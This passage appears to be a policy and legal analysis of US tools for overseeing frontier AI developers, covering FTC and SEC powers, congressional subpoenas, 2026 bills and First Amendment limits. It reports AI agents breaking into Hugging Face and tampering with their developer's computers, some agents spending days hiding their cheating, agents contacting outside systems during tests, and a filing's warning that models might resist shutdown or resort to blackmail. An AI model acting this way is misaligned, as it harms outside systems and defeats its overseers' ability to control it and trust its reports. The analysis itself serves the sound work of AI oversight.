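The agency confirmed the October demands but declined to say more, and it had not accused either company of breaking the law at that point. Even if the FTC wins a case over a company's first deceptive act, it can generally only get an order to stop, with civil penalties if the company later breaks that order. Politics may also matter, because FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson sits on the White House AI task force, which Engadget considers more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulating it.

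### How far the FTC could reach in the test case

The FTC would struggle to justify a civil investigative demand about the new model in the test case, because no consumer uses it and the developer has made no public claims about it. A claim about the company's general practices could justify one, however. For example, if the developer had told customers that it never uses a model internally before completing certain safety tests, the FTC could ask for the test records of every model its staff use.

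Section 6(b) is much better suited to finding a secret model. The FTC could order each leading developer to list every model it had trained with more than 10^25 operations, released or not, and to state how long research projects took before and after staff began using each one. This would avoid Kwon and Casper's circularity problem. The agency would also have a good reason to ask, because a company whose research takes half as long may soon gain a large lead over its competitors, and the FTC's 2024 study was about competition in AI. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the agency would need approval from the White House budget office only if it asked ten or more companies the same questions.

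Section 6(b) covers "annual" reports, so the FTC could even require developers to report every year. In the 1970s it collected yearly figures from several hundred large manufacturers on each of their lines of business, and a federal appeals court upheld the program in 1978. Unlike section 705, section 6(b) has no expiry date. But with yearly reports, the FTC could be unaware of a new model for most of a year.

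### When a public company must report a cyber incident

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, as CNA explains. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the company's finances. After discovering an incident, a company may not unreasonably delay deciding whether it is material. The Attorney General can postpone disclosure if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

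The SEC wrote this rule for companies that get hacked. Its definition covers unauthorized events on or through a company's systems that endanger the company's own systems or data. If the new model in the test case broke into another company's servers, the victim might have to tell its investors, but the developer could argue that its own systems were never in danger. That argument would be weaker if the model had also tampered with the developer's computers, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did with OpenAI's.

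The rule did not apply to OpenAI, which was not a public company. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has still not listed its shares or publicly filed to do so, though a company can submit a draft filing to the SEC confidentially. Other frontier developers are public. Alphabet and Meta have been for years, and SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, listed in June 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

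### What Anthropic told investors

To sell shares to the public, a US company must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, that describes its business, finances and material risks. SEC staff check whether the disclosure is adequate, but don't judge whether the company's products are safe. If the statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out a required fact, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. After listing, the company must file quarterly and annual reports, which its chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify.

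Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October. It devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that its models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail to keep running (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also said it could not guarantee it would correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

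In passages that bear directly on the test case, Anthropic told investors that its models now contribute to its research and that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". It also said that a flaw in one model might pass to its successors and be hard to detect. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

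The financial disclosures are far more exact. The Tech Portal reports, citing an amended version of the filing, that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion of that within 12 months. Investors therefore know a good deal about how much computing power it intends to buy, which California does not require it to disclose publicly. The warnings about capabilities give them much less information about what the newest unreleased model can do.

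### Material to investors, dangerous to others

Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would affect the company (*Basic v. Levinson*, 1988). This can give a very different answer from a test based on danger to the public.

Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing an accident that would cost other people $100 billion. The expected cost to the public is $100 million a year (0.001 × $100 billion). Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $20 million a year, or 0.1% of the company's value. Share prices often move by more than that in an hour, so an investor could reasonably ignore a risk that a safety regulator would want to know about.

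By contrast, the halved project times in the test case would matter enormously to investors, mostly as good news, but the developer wouldn't necessarily have to announce them. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence breaks the SEC's main anti-fraud rule only if it makes a statement misleading.

In 1963 Texas Gulf Sulphur struck a very rich body of ore in Ontario and kept the discovery secret while it bought the surrounding land. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), a federal appeals court accepted that the company could have good business reasons to delay the news, but held that insiders who knew about the ore could not buy shares in the meantime. A publicly traded AI developer could similarly use a secret model for months without announcing it, provided that the people who knew did not trade on the information.

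In 2021 the federal appeals court for California and other western states allowed a lawsuit against Alphabet for warning that security failures might happen when it had allegedly already discovered one. A developer would risk a similar lawsuit if its regular reports warned investors that AI "may" one day speed up its research when this had already happened. It could reduce that risk by writing that AI "increasingly contributes" to its research, a true statement that would tell the public very little.

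If the developer were private, it would have none of these regular reporting duties. Anti-fraud rules would still apply when it sold shares to private investors. It would probably tell those investors about the faster research to raise money, but the government would not receive a copy of what it told them.

### How a congressional committee compels answers

Most congressional inquiries begin with a letter, which a company can lawfully ignore. But knowingly making a material false statement in reply to an authorized investigation is a crime. If the company doesn't cooperate, the committee can subpoena documents or testimony. To issue a subpoena, Senate committees usually need either a vote or agreement between the chair and the senior member of the minority party.

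A congressional subpoena must serve a legislative purpose. The Supreme Court has interpreted this requirement generously since *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), and it is enough that Congress could pass a law on the subject. Congress may not investigate merely to expose or punish someone, and the subject must fall within the committee's authority. AI companies would find it hard to convince a court that a subpoena lacks a legislative purpose while Congress is considering so many AI bills.

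If the company defies the subpoena, Congress has two practical ways to enforce it:

1. **Criminal contempt.** The full House or Senate votes to refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. A conviction can bring up to a year in prison.
2. **A civil lawsuit.** The Senate can authorize its lawyers to ask a federal court to order compliance. If the company disobeys, the court can impose growing fines until it gives in.

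(Each chamber can also arrest people itself, but neither has done so since the 1930s.)

The civil route works, but it is slow. A Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising site, in October 2015. In March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to enforce the subpoena, and a judge ordered him to comply that August, ten months after the subpoena.

Congress offers companies much less confidentiality than the FTC does. Committees often agree to protect sensitive documents, but the Constitution prevents anyone from suing a member who reveals one in a hearing. A developer asked for its model's source code therefore has good reason to worry that the code might be disclosed.

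### The Hawley inquiry

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management. On 9 September 2026 he sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the Hugging Face break-in, with a deadline of 1 October. *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) first reported the letter.

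The letter requested far more than any state law requires. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), Hawley asked OpenAI to name every model involved, provide a timestamped timeline and explain why it had continued its tests after earlier warnings. He also requested source code, logs, internal communications and the agreements governing its outside auditors' work.

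He knew what to ask largely because OpenAI had already published a report and let three outside researchers spend six days examining the incident. He knew, for example, that one unreleased model accounted for 95% of the attack activity, that the researchers had been unable to question it, and that OpenAI had redacted many details about it. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman the same day about agents using public websites to coordinate, also following up on evidence that had already come out.

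Hawley has obtained little that the public can see. OpenAI responded to the senators' inquiries by pointing to its investigation and published report (Scripps News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*). Hawley said that Altman declined an invitation to testify at a hearing on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Neither side appears to have published written answers or documents, and there is no public sign that the subcommittee issued a subpoena.

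The subcommittee learned more from outsiders such as Chris Painter, president of METR, who testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that some spent days trying to hide their cheating. He urged companies and the government to publish more about what frontier models can do. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

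Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) describes the inquiry as a mild concession to public anger about AI. The inquiry does have a plausible legislative purpose, though. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley has outlined a bill to make companies liable for agents they design recklessly. The details of the break-in would help him write that bill.

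A parallel request from the House shows how a company can answer a letter without disclosing much. Representative Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI in August for its logs of the incident. In his follow-up letter, he complained that the company had sent no logs and had mostly referred him to public reports. In a footnote to its reply, OpenAI acknowledged earlier incidents in May and June but did not describe them or say how many there were. It had still not told Casar how often a model in internal use had exceeded its authority over the past year. A regulator would want to ask the developer in the test case nearly the same question.

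Casar couldn't issue a subpoena because Democrats did not then control the House. They won both chambers in November and will take over the subpoena power on 3 January 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Hawley will lose his chairmanship less than four months after opening his inquiry. Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the full Homeland Security Committee, plans an early hearing on AI risks (CBS News, *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*, 2026), but she doesn't have to continue Hawley's inquiry.

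Committees can act faster when both parties are angry. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee approved a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that would take effect if he missed a hearing two weeks later. WSOC-TV's *Takeaways from a combative Senate hearing for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* reports that nobody audibly objected.

### Before and after a leak

Suppose the developer in the test case has used its new model for six months without an incident or a leak. The FTC has no consumer complaint to investigate, congressional committees have no reason to write to the company, and any SEC filings contain only a general sentence about AI and research. Then an engineer tells a reporter that projects now take half the time.

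| Power | What officials could now demand | The main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Section 6(b) order | Project dates and a list of models, from this developer and its rivals | Weeks to answer, then perhaps a court case |
| Civil investigative demand | Test records and internal messages that contradict a public claim | The FTC needs a possible violation |
| SEC investigation | Evidence that the company misled investors about its research | Silence may be lawful |
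| Congressional subpoena | Nearly any document, and testimony from the researchers | The committee must agree to issue it and the full chamber to enforce it |

The engineer's single sentence would be enough to guide all four. Officials could ask for the dates of particular projects and the names of the teams involved, which would make a vague answer much harder for the developer to defend. A committee might not need to approach the developer first, because the FTC can share confidential material with Congress if it notifies the company that supplied it.

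## Federal bills and proposals of 2026

Section 705 and the FTC's powers let officials question AI developers, but neither requires developers to disclose unprompted what their models can do. Three bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would create that duty. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the House on 25 June. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July. Two senators from each party introduced the AI Systems Transparency Act on 24 September, as Gold reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026).

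| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Systems Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that Commerce designates as risky | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for big spenders | Certain AI companies, with open or closed models |
| Trigger | Dangerous behavior, a dangerous capability or a near miss | A release, an incident or a date in the calendar | A new release or substantial change |
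| Content | A detailed description of what happened or what the model can do | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries and audits | Data collected, safeguards for users and measures against misuse |
| Recipient or enforcer | Commerce, which informs congressional leaders | The public, Commerce and state attorneys general who opt in | The FTC enforces |
| Deadline | Seven days | 72 hours for incidents, every three months for internal use | Updates follow releases and changes |
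| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day | $1 million a day for most breaches | Depends on the FTC's enforcement powers |
| Internal use | Covered if Commerce designates the model | Covered | Probably not covered |

Congress has passed none of the 2026 bills. Both House bills, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (LegiScan, 2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026), went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

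### Reporting what a model has become able to do

Most of the laws already in force wait for a release or an accident. Moran's bill would also make a developer report a capability, even if nobody has used it to do harm. The seven days would start when the developer knows or reasonably believes that one of these things has happened:

- the model tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators or get into systems without permission;
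- someone steals the model's weights or makes a credible attempt to, or the model tries to copy them out itself;
- the model could materially speed up serious cyberattacks or help people build weapons they could not otherwise build;
- the model, "when unprompted", shows that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research;
- one of these events nearly happened, and luck rather than the developer's safeguards prevented a serious danger.

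The Commerce Department could add to the list by regulation. The break-in at Hugging Face would almost certainly have qualified, because the bill doesn't require an injury. The bill's exception for behavior that a test is designed to provoke probably wouldn't apply, and the similar exception in SB 53 probably wouldn't either.

The bill would give Commerce 180 days to set the "capability or other thresholds" that determine which models are covered. That makes it the only one of the three that could clearly cover the more efficient variant in the test case, trained with 7.5 × 10^25 operations. However, a developer may not know that its model has crossed a capability threshold until it runs the right test, and the bill doesn't require it to run any.

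On a literal reading, the fourth item on the list would not require the developer in the test case to report anything, because the researchers finish their projects in half the time by prompting the model to do some of the work. The item otherwise seems to fit the case closely, since *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, names AI systems "accelerating their own development" among the reasons for the bill.

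A regulator could argue for a looser reading of "unprompted", such as one that includes a model carrying out a whole project after a single instruction. That reading would cover only some of the researchers' work, and the developer would be the first to decide which parts. The developer must also know or reasonably believe that the speed-up could have serious implications for national security or public safety. Congress could remove the first obstacle by deleting the words "when unprompted". If it left them in, Commerce could probably get the same result by using its power to add reportable events.

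The Commerce Department could subpoena records and testimony to find out whether a developer had complied, which California's Office of Emergency Services cannot do under SB 53. If the developer in the test case disclosed nothing for 30 days, it could owe $60 million, as much as its maximum fine under the EU AI Act.

In exchange, the bill offers developers unusual protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate that company or punish it for anything except breaking the reporting law. Officials could still act on a report to prevent a danger to the public, and prosecutors could still bring a case based on evidence they found independently. The protection should make companies more candid. But if Commerce learned from a report that a developer's research had doubled in speed,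 it would have to show that any response was meant to prevent a danger and not to regulate the company.

Settling definitions may take much longer than 180 days. Commenting on a different federal proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed to the law on cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, the government still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

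### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act borrows heavily from the state laws. It uses California's 10^26 threshold and a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk, New York's 72-hour deadline and register of developers, and Illinois's yearly audit. The sponsors developed the bill as part of a larger package, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft of that package could override all three state laws.

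A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. Every frontier model developer would have to report incidents and publish a report with each new release. "Large" developers would also have to publish a safety framework, register every year, hire an auditor and summarize the risks of internal use. "Very large" developers would also have to undergo a tougher outside assessment.

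The tiers depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, and a company has to pass both tests:

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

If the developer in the test case had earned $2 billion and spent $1 billion on AI in each of the last three years, its $6 billion of revenue would meet the test for a "very large" developer but its $3 billion of spending would not, so it would count only as "large". The revenue threshold for the large tier is low enough that it would cover laboratories that have barely begun to sell anything. A laboratory that sold nothing would still avoid most of the duties, however much it spent.

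The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider more efficient training methods, but the only change the Under Secretary could make in response would be to cover fewer models. If developers learned to build the test case's model with a quarter of the compute, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it again.

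The bill defines a critical safety incident much more broadly than California does. Loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt, and so would any unauthorized access to its weights. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis of the bill, observes that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm and that the sponsors cut the reporting deadline from the 15 days in the parent draft. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within three days of having good reason to believe it had happened.

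The bill's provisions on internal use largely repeat SB 53. A large developer would send a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments every three months, or on another schedule the Under Secretary accepts. As under SB 53, the developer in the test case could leave out the halved project times. The Under Secretary could make that harder by setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks, including how developers identify dangerous capabilities. But *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) calls this rulemaking authority "narrow", and the rule would have to connect research speed to catastrophic risk.

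The assessment for very large developers is more promising. Assessors would judge whether a company's framework was good enough, whereas an Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed it. They would have access to staff, records and systems, cover internal use, and report to the government at least every six months. If a new capability made an earlier finding out of date, they would have seven days to say so. An assessor could tell Commerce that a framework was inadequate because it ignored research speed. However, the developer in the test case would need to more than triple its spending before it had to hire an assessor.

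The federal government would also receive more information than California does. A developer that redacted a published document would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. A separate clause seems to conflict with this requirement because it gives officials only a redacted copy of the yearly audit report. Congress would need to clarify which rule it intended.

Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. If the developer in the test case sent an internal-use summary 90 days late, it could owe $90 million, compared with $1 million in California. Failing to register would cost only $10,000 a day. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer that reported a serious danger would know that the government might stop its work.

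### The Senate's disclosure bill

The AI Systems Transparency Act is closer to a consumer protection law. According to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*, companies would disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and what they do to prevent misuse or dangerous operation. They would update the disclosures when they released a new model or substantially changed an existing one.

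In the test case, the developer would describe its older model and would probably not have to disclose anything about the new one until its release. Even then, a list of safeguards would not have to include test results. The bill would still help the FTC with ordinary deception cases, because the agency could compare a company's official claims with its records.

The choice of the FTC could reduce support for the bill. Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, commented on an earlier House transparency bill in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. He said companies might welcome a federal standard but be wary of FTC rulemaking, because critics accuse the agency of being politicized. TechNet, an industry group, told Bloomberg Government that it supports federal transparency rules.

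### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

The framework proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation comes closest to covering what a regulator would want to know in the test case. It would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models and would let the federal government examine that process more closely, DiMolfetta reported on 26 October.

Six weeks earlier, the group had joined dozens of others in a letter to Senate leaders (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that neither lawmakers nor the public had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". They asked for independent evaluation of both AI development and finished models, including before a company uses a model internally. They argued that transparency would keep falling short without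 binding federal standards.

"How a company uses AI in research" could mean a paragraph of description, which the EU's Code of Practice already requires from its signatories. A number would be far more useful for comparing developers or spotting a sudden change, and the obvious one is:

speed-up = average project time without the model ÷ average project time with it

Suppose researchers in the test case used to spend 40 working days on a typical project, with 24 days spent writing code and analyzing results and 16 spent waiting for experiments to run. The new model cuts the coding and analysis to four days and leaves the waiting time unchanged. The project now takes 20 days, so the speed-up is 40 ÷ 20 = 2.

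The developer could honestly report other figures. If it measured only coding and analysis, the speed-up would be 24 ÷ 4 = 6. If it averaged over the whole company, and 40 of every 100 projects still ran without the new model, the average project would take (60 × 20 + 40 × 40) ÷ 100 = 28 days, and the speed-up would be 40 ÷ 28, or about 1.4. A company would choose 6 to impress investors or 1.4 to avoid attention. A rule therefore has to specify which projects count, when each one starts and ends, and what they are compared with.

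Comparing project times is the hardest part. Researchers with a better tool tend to attempt harder projects, so project times might hardly fall even if the company was learning much faster. Researchers may also use the model mainly on the work that suits it best, which would make the speed-up look too large. The developer could deal with both problems by listing its upcoming projects and randomly choosing which ones to do without the model. But if it did ten projects each quarter without the model and each took 20 extra working days, it would lose 200 working days of project time a quarter. Few companies would accept that willingly, and a law requiring it would slow research.

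Collecting dates takes much less work. A developer already knows roughly when its projects began and finished and which models its staff used, so it could send that list rather than an average. Officials could then calculate the speed-up in several ways and check whether the result depended on the method. The developer could still manipulate the list by splitting large projects into small ones, but it would have to do so consistently, and its engineers would notice.

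Confidentiality is a more serious objection. If a developer published a reliable twofold speed-up, rivals would know it had found something worth copying, and foreign intelligence services would know which company to target. This is a good argument against publishing the figure but a weaker one against filing it confidentially, since the FRONTIER Act would already have Commerce hold developers' full safety frameworks and summaries of internal risks. Publishing only broad bands, such as "below 1.5" and "1.5 to 3", would protect some of the detail but give the developer a strong reason to prefer the company-wide average of 1.4, which falls in the lower band.

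Even an accurate figure would not show how fast AI itself was improving. If the developer has no spare chips for experiments, its researchers may finish each project in half the time and then wait longer to start the next. To tell whether the company was getting twice as much research done, officials would need to know how many projects it completed and how much compute those projects used.

### Other proposals from the autumn

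MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a plan that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published on 7 October. Under the plan, NIST would write safety standards, and developers would disclose material risks and report dangerous cyber capabilities, failures of critical safeguards and loss of control over autonomous agents. The Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a broad AI package. MeriTalk noted that Cantwell could return as the committee's chair if Democrats won the Senate. Hendrix and Jackson report that Democrats won it in November.

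Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own draft bill. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish their findings and submit to independent evaluation. The government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, but only if a judge agreed, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Secretary could issue the order directly. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that developers might pay the evaluators' salaries, as they already do for the audits in Illinois.

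Three Democratic senators led by Mark Warner of Virginia have introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration has so far preferred agreements with AI companies. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An external auditor could learn a great deal about a company's internal models, but the accord does not penalize companies that ignore the auditor's findings.

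Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that coordinates the administration's AI strategy, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence" in official documents.) The Force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. That deadline falls four weeks into the new Congress.

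Clayton wants a process for reporting incidents quickly and fully. According to MeriTalk (2026), he gave an example on 17 October of why the Force was considering making such reports compulsory: Anthropic's agents had sent visa applications to the State Department during testing.

That example shows how hard the drafting would be. Anyone can fill in a public web form, so the agents did not obviously gain unauthorized access to anything. Under Moran's bill, Anthropic would have had to report the applications if the agents had got around a safeguard, but perhaps not if someone had left a test connected to the internet and the agents had done what they were told. Under the FRONTIER Act, reporting would depend on whether the incident was a "loss of control", a phrase the bill doesn't define. A rule based on consequences, such as any unplanned contact between a model under test and an outside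 system, would cover the visa applications more easily but would also produce many trivial reports.

The Force can only make recommendations. To require reporting without a new law, Trump would need to use an existing statute, and the Defense Production Act would be an obvious candidate if Congress renews it.

### The case for existing law and voluntary controls

Trump has argued against new rules in posts quoted by Truthout, calling the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax" and writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The Straits Times reports that his administration has relied on voluntary pledges and executive orders intended to sustain the AI boom, which technology leaders credit with driving the economy.

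Clayton argues that a company is already responsible if its product hacks a website, and that the government needs candid conversations with developers to stay informed without "holding people back". When officials learned of the visa applications, he said, they immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and fix the problem. The administration has also gone further than conversation, with a June order that kept Anthropic's most advanced models suspended for nearly three weeks.

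Speed is the best argument for this approach. The White House can agree on a reporting process with six companies in a few weeks, while a statutory definition can take years, as it did with the 2022 cyber law. Officials can also change the process when models change. A company may speak more frankly in private than in a filing its lawyers have checked for liability, which is presumably why Moran's bill restricts how the government can use its reports.

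But the government could respond to the visa applications only because it knew about them. Voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies. The developer in the test case is not one of the six companies that signed the accord, and its new model has caused no accident to discuss. Outsiders have trouble judging what the government asks even of the companies that do cooperate. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

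## Constitutional limits and federal pre-emption of state law

Courts can block a disclosure law passed by Congress or a state. An American developer could object that the law compels it to speak, is an unreasonable search, or takes its trade secrets without payment. The developer could also argue that federal law pre-empts, or displaces, a state's disclosure law.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and it protects companies too. Courts review disclosure laws under one of three levels of scrutiny. Under rational basis review, a law needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim, and it nearly always survives. Under intermediate scrutiny, it must directly advance a substantial public interest without compelling much more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and the least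 restrictive means, and few laws pass. Most disputes about disclosure laws are therefore about which level applies.

*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) sets the most lenient rule. An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose those potential costs. A state may require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Lower courts have since accepted other purposes, such as public health.

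*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) narrowed the *Zauderer* rule. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. It did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about products.

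In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, considered a law that required large social media platforms to report to the state Attorney General twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The state would publish the reports. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that this part of the law probably failed, because it made companies take positions on politically disputed categories. The ruling also covered statistics about posts in those categories.

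### Why a published opinion is more exposed than a confidential fact

The compelled speech cases guard against a government making private speakers support one side of an argument. Requiring a developer to publish its view of whether its model could cause a catastrophe comes much closer to this than requiring it to send an agency the dates of a training run, because the developer must take a position on a disputed question and state it publicly to its customers.

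Opinions about risk can also fail the "uncontroversial" test on scientific grounds. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit blocked California from requiring cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate, because most regulators disagreed that it caused cancer. AI risk is disputed too, and Trump's description of an AI takeover as a "hoax" would help a developer argue that the subject is political.

A law that makes companies report their opinions can be unconstitutional even if the reports are kept confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required online businesses to report how their services might harm children, including through harmful content. The state could demand the reports but had to keep them confidential. The court objected that the law made companies form opinions about harmful speech and then act on them.

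The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) is the most helpful case for regulators. If a drug costs at least $100 a month and its price rose by 10% or more in a year, Oregon makes the drug company report its costs, its profits and its reasons for the increase. The state publishes most of the answers. The court upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, treating the reports as commercial speech because they contain economic information about drugs on the market. Judge Bea dissented in part because he thought a company's explanation of its pricing strategy was fully protected speech.

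The court distinguishes reports to an agency from messages that a company must deliver to the public, and finds "several compelling reasons" against presuming strict scrutiny for the reports. It relies partly on two cases from other federal appeals courts, one about taxpayers reporting cash transactions and the other about investment managers reporting their holdings. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, on the legal blog Part of the Appeal, concludes that agency reports now face strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit only if they require a political or ideological statement. The drug industry association PhRMA (2026), which lost the case, instead describes a narrower holding about "product-specific" information.

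| | Confidential report to an agency | Published statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about the company's business | Usually lenient scrutiny, as with cash transactions | Lenient under *Zauderer* if it concerns something the company sells; less certain otherwise |
| Opinion on a disputed subject | Strict scrutiny in *NetChoice v. Bonta* | Strict scrutiny in *X Corp. v. Bonta* |

The part of SB 53 most vulnerable to constitutional challenge is therefore the published summary of catastrophic risk assessments. The confidential summaries about internal use are the next most vulnerable because they also contain opinions about risk. But California has good arguments for both requirements. The law does not tell developers what to conclude, and the risks it covers are mass casualties and physical destruction, whereas the laws in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* dealt with speech that users could lawfully post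 or read. Reports of compute or incidents are the easiest to defend.

PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to overturn *Stolfi*. In its reply brief, PhRMA warns that the ruling lets governments justify almost any compelled statement by invoking "transparency". On 22 June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its view of the case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. In *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge*, Morgan (2026) notes that the Court makes only about a dozen such requests each term, out of thousands of petitions, and reads such a request as a sign that the Court is considering taking the case. Morgan's organization, the Washington Legal Foundation, usually sides with business. A decision against Oregon would weaken the main precedent that California now relies on against xAI.

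### xAI's suit against California

The most relevant pending AI case concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI, which makes Grok and now calls itself SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect.

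Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* sets out xAI's three claims against California's law: that it compels speech and discriminates by viewpoint, destroys trade secrets, and is unconstitutionally vague. xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California argues for rational basis review and says consumers need accurate information to choose a product.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). But he found that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026). That was not enough, because a company must show that it will probably win to have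 a law suspended during a case.

xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit judges seemed skeptical of its case and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

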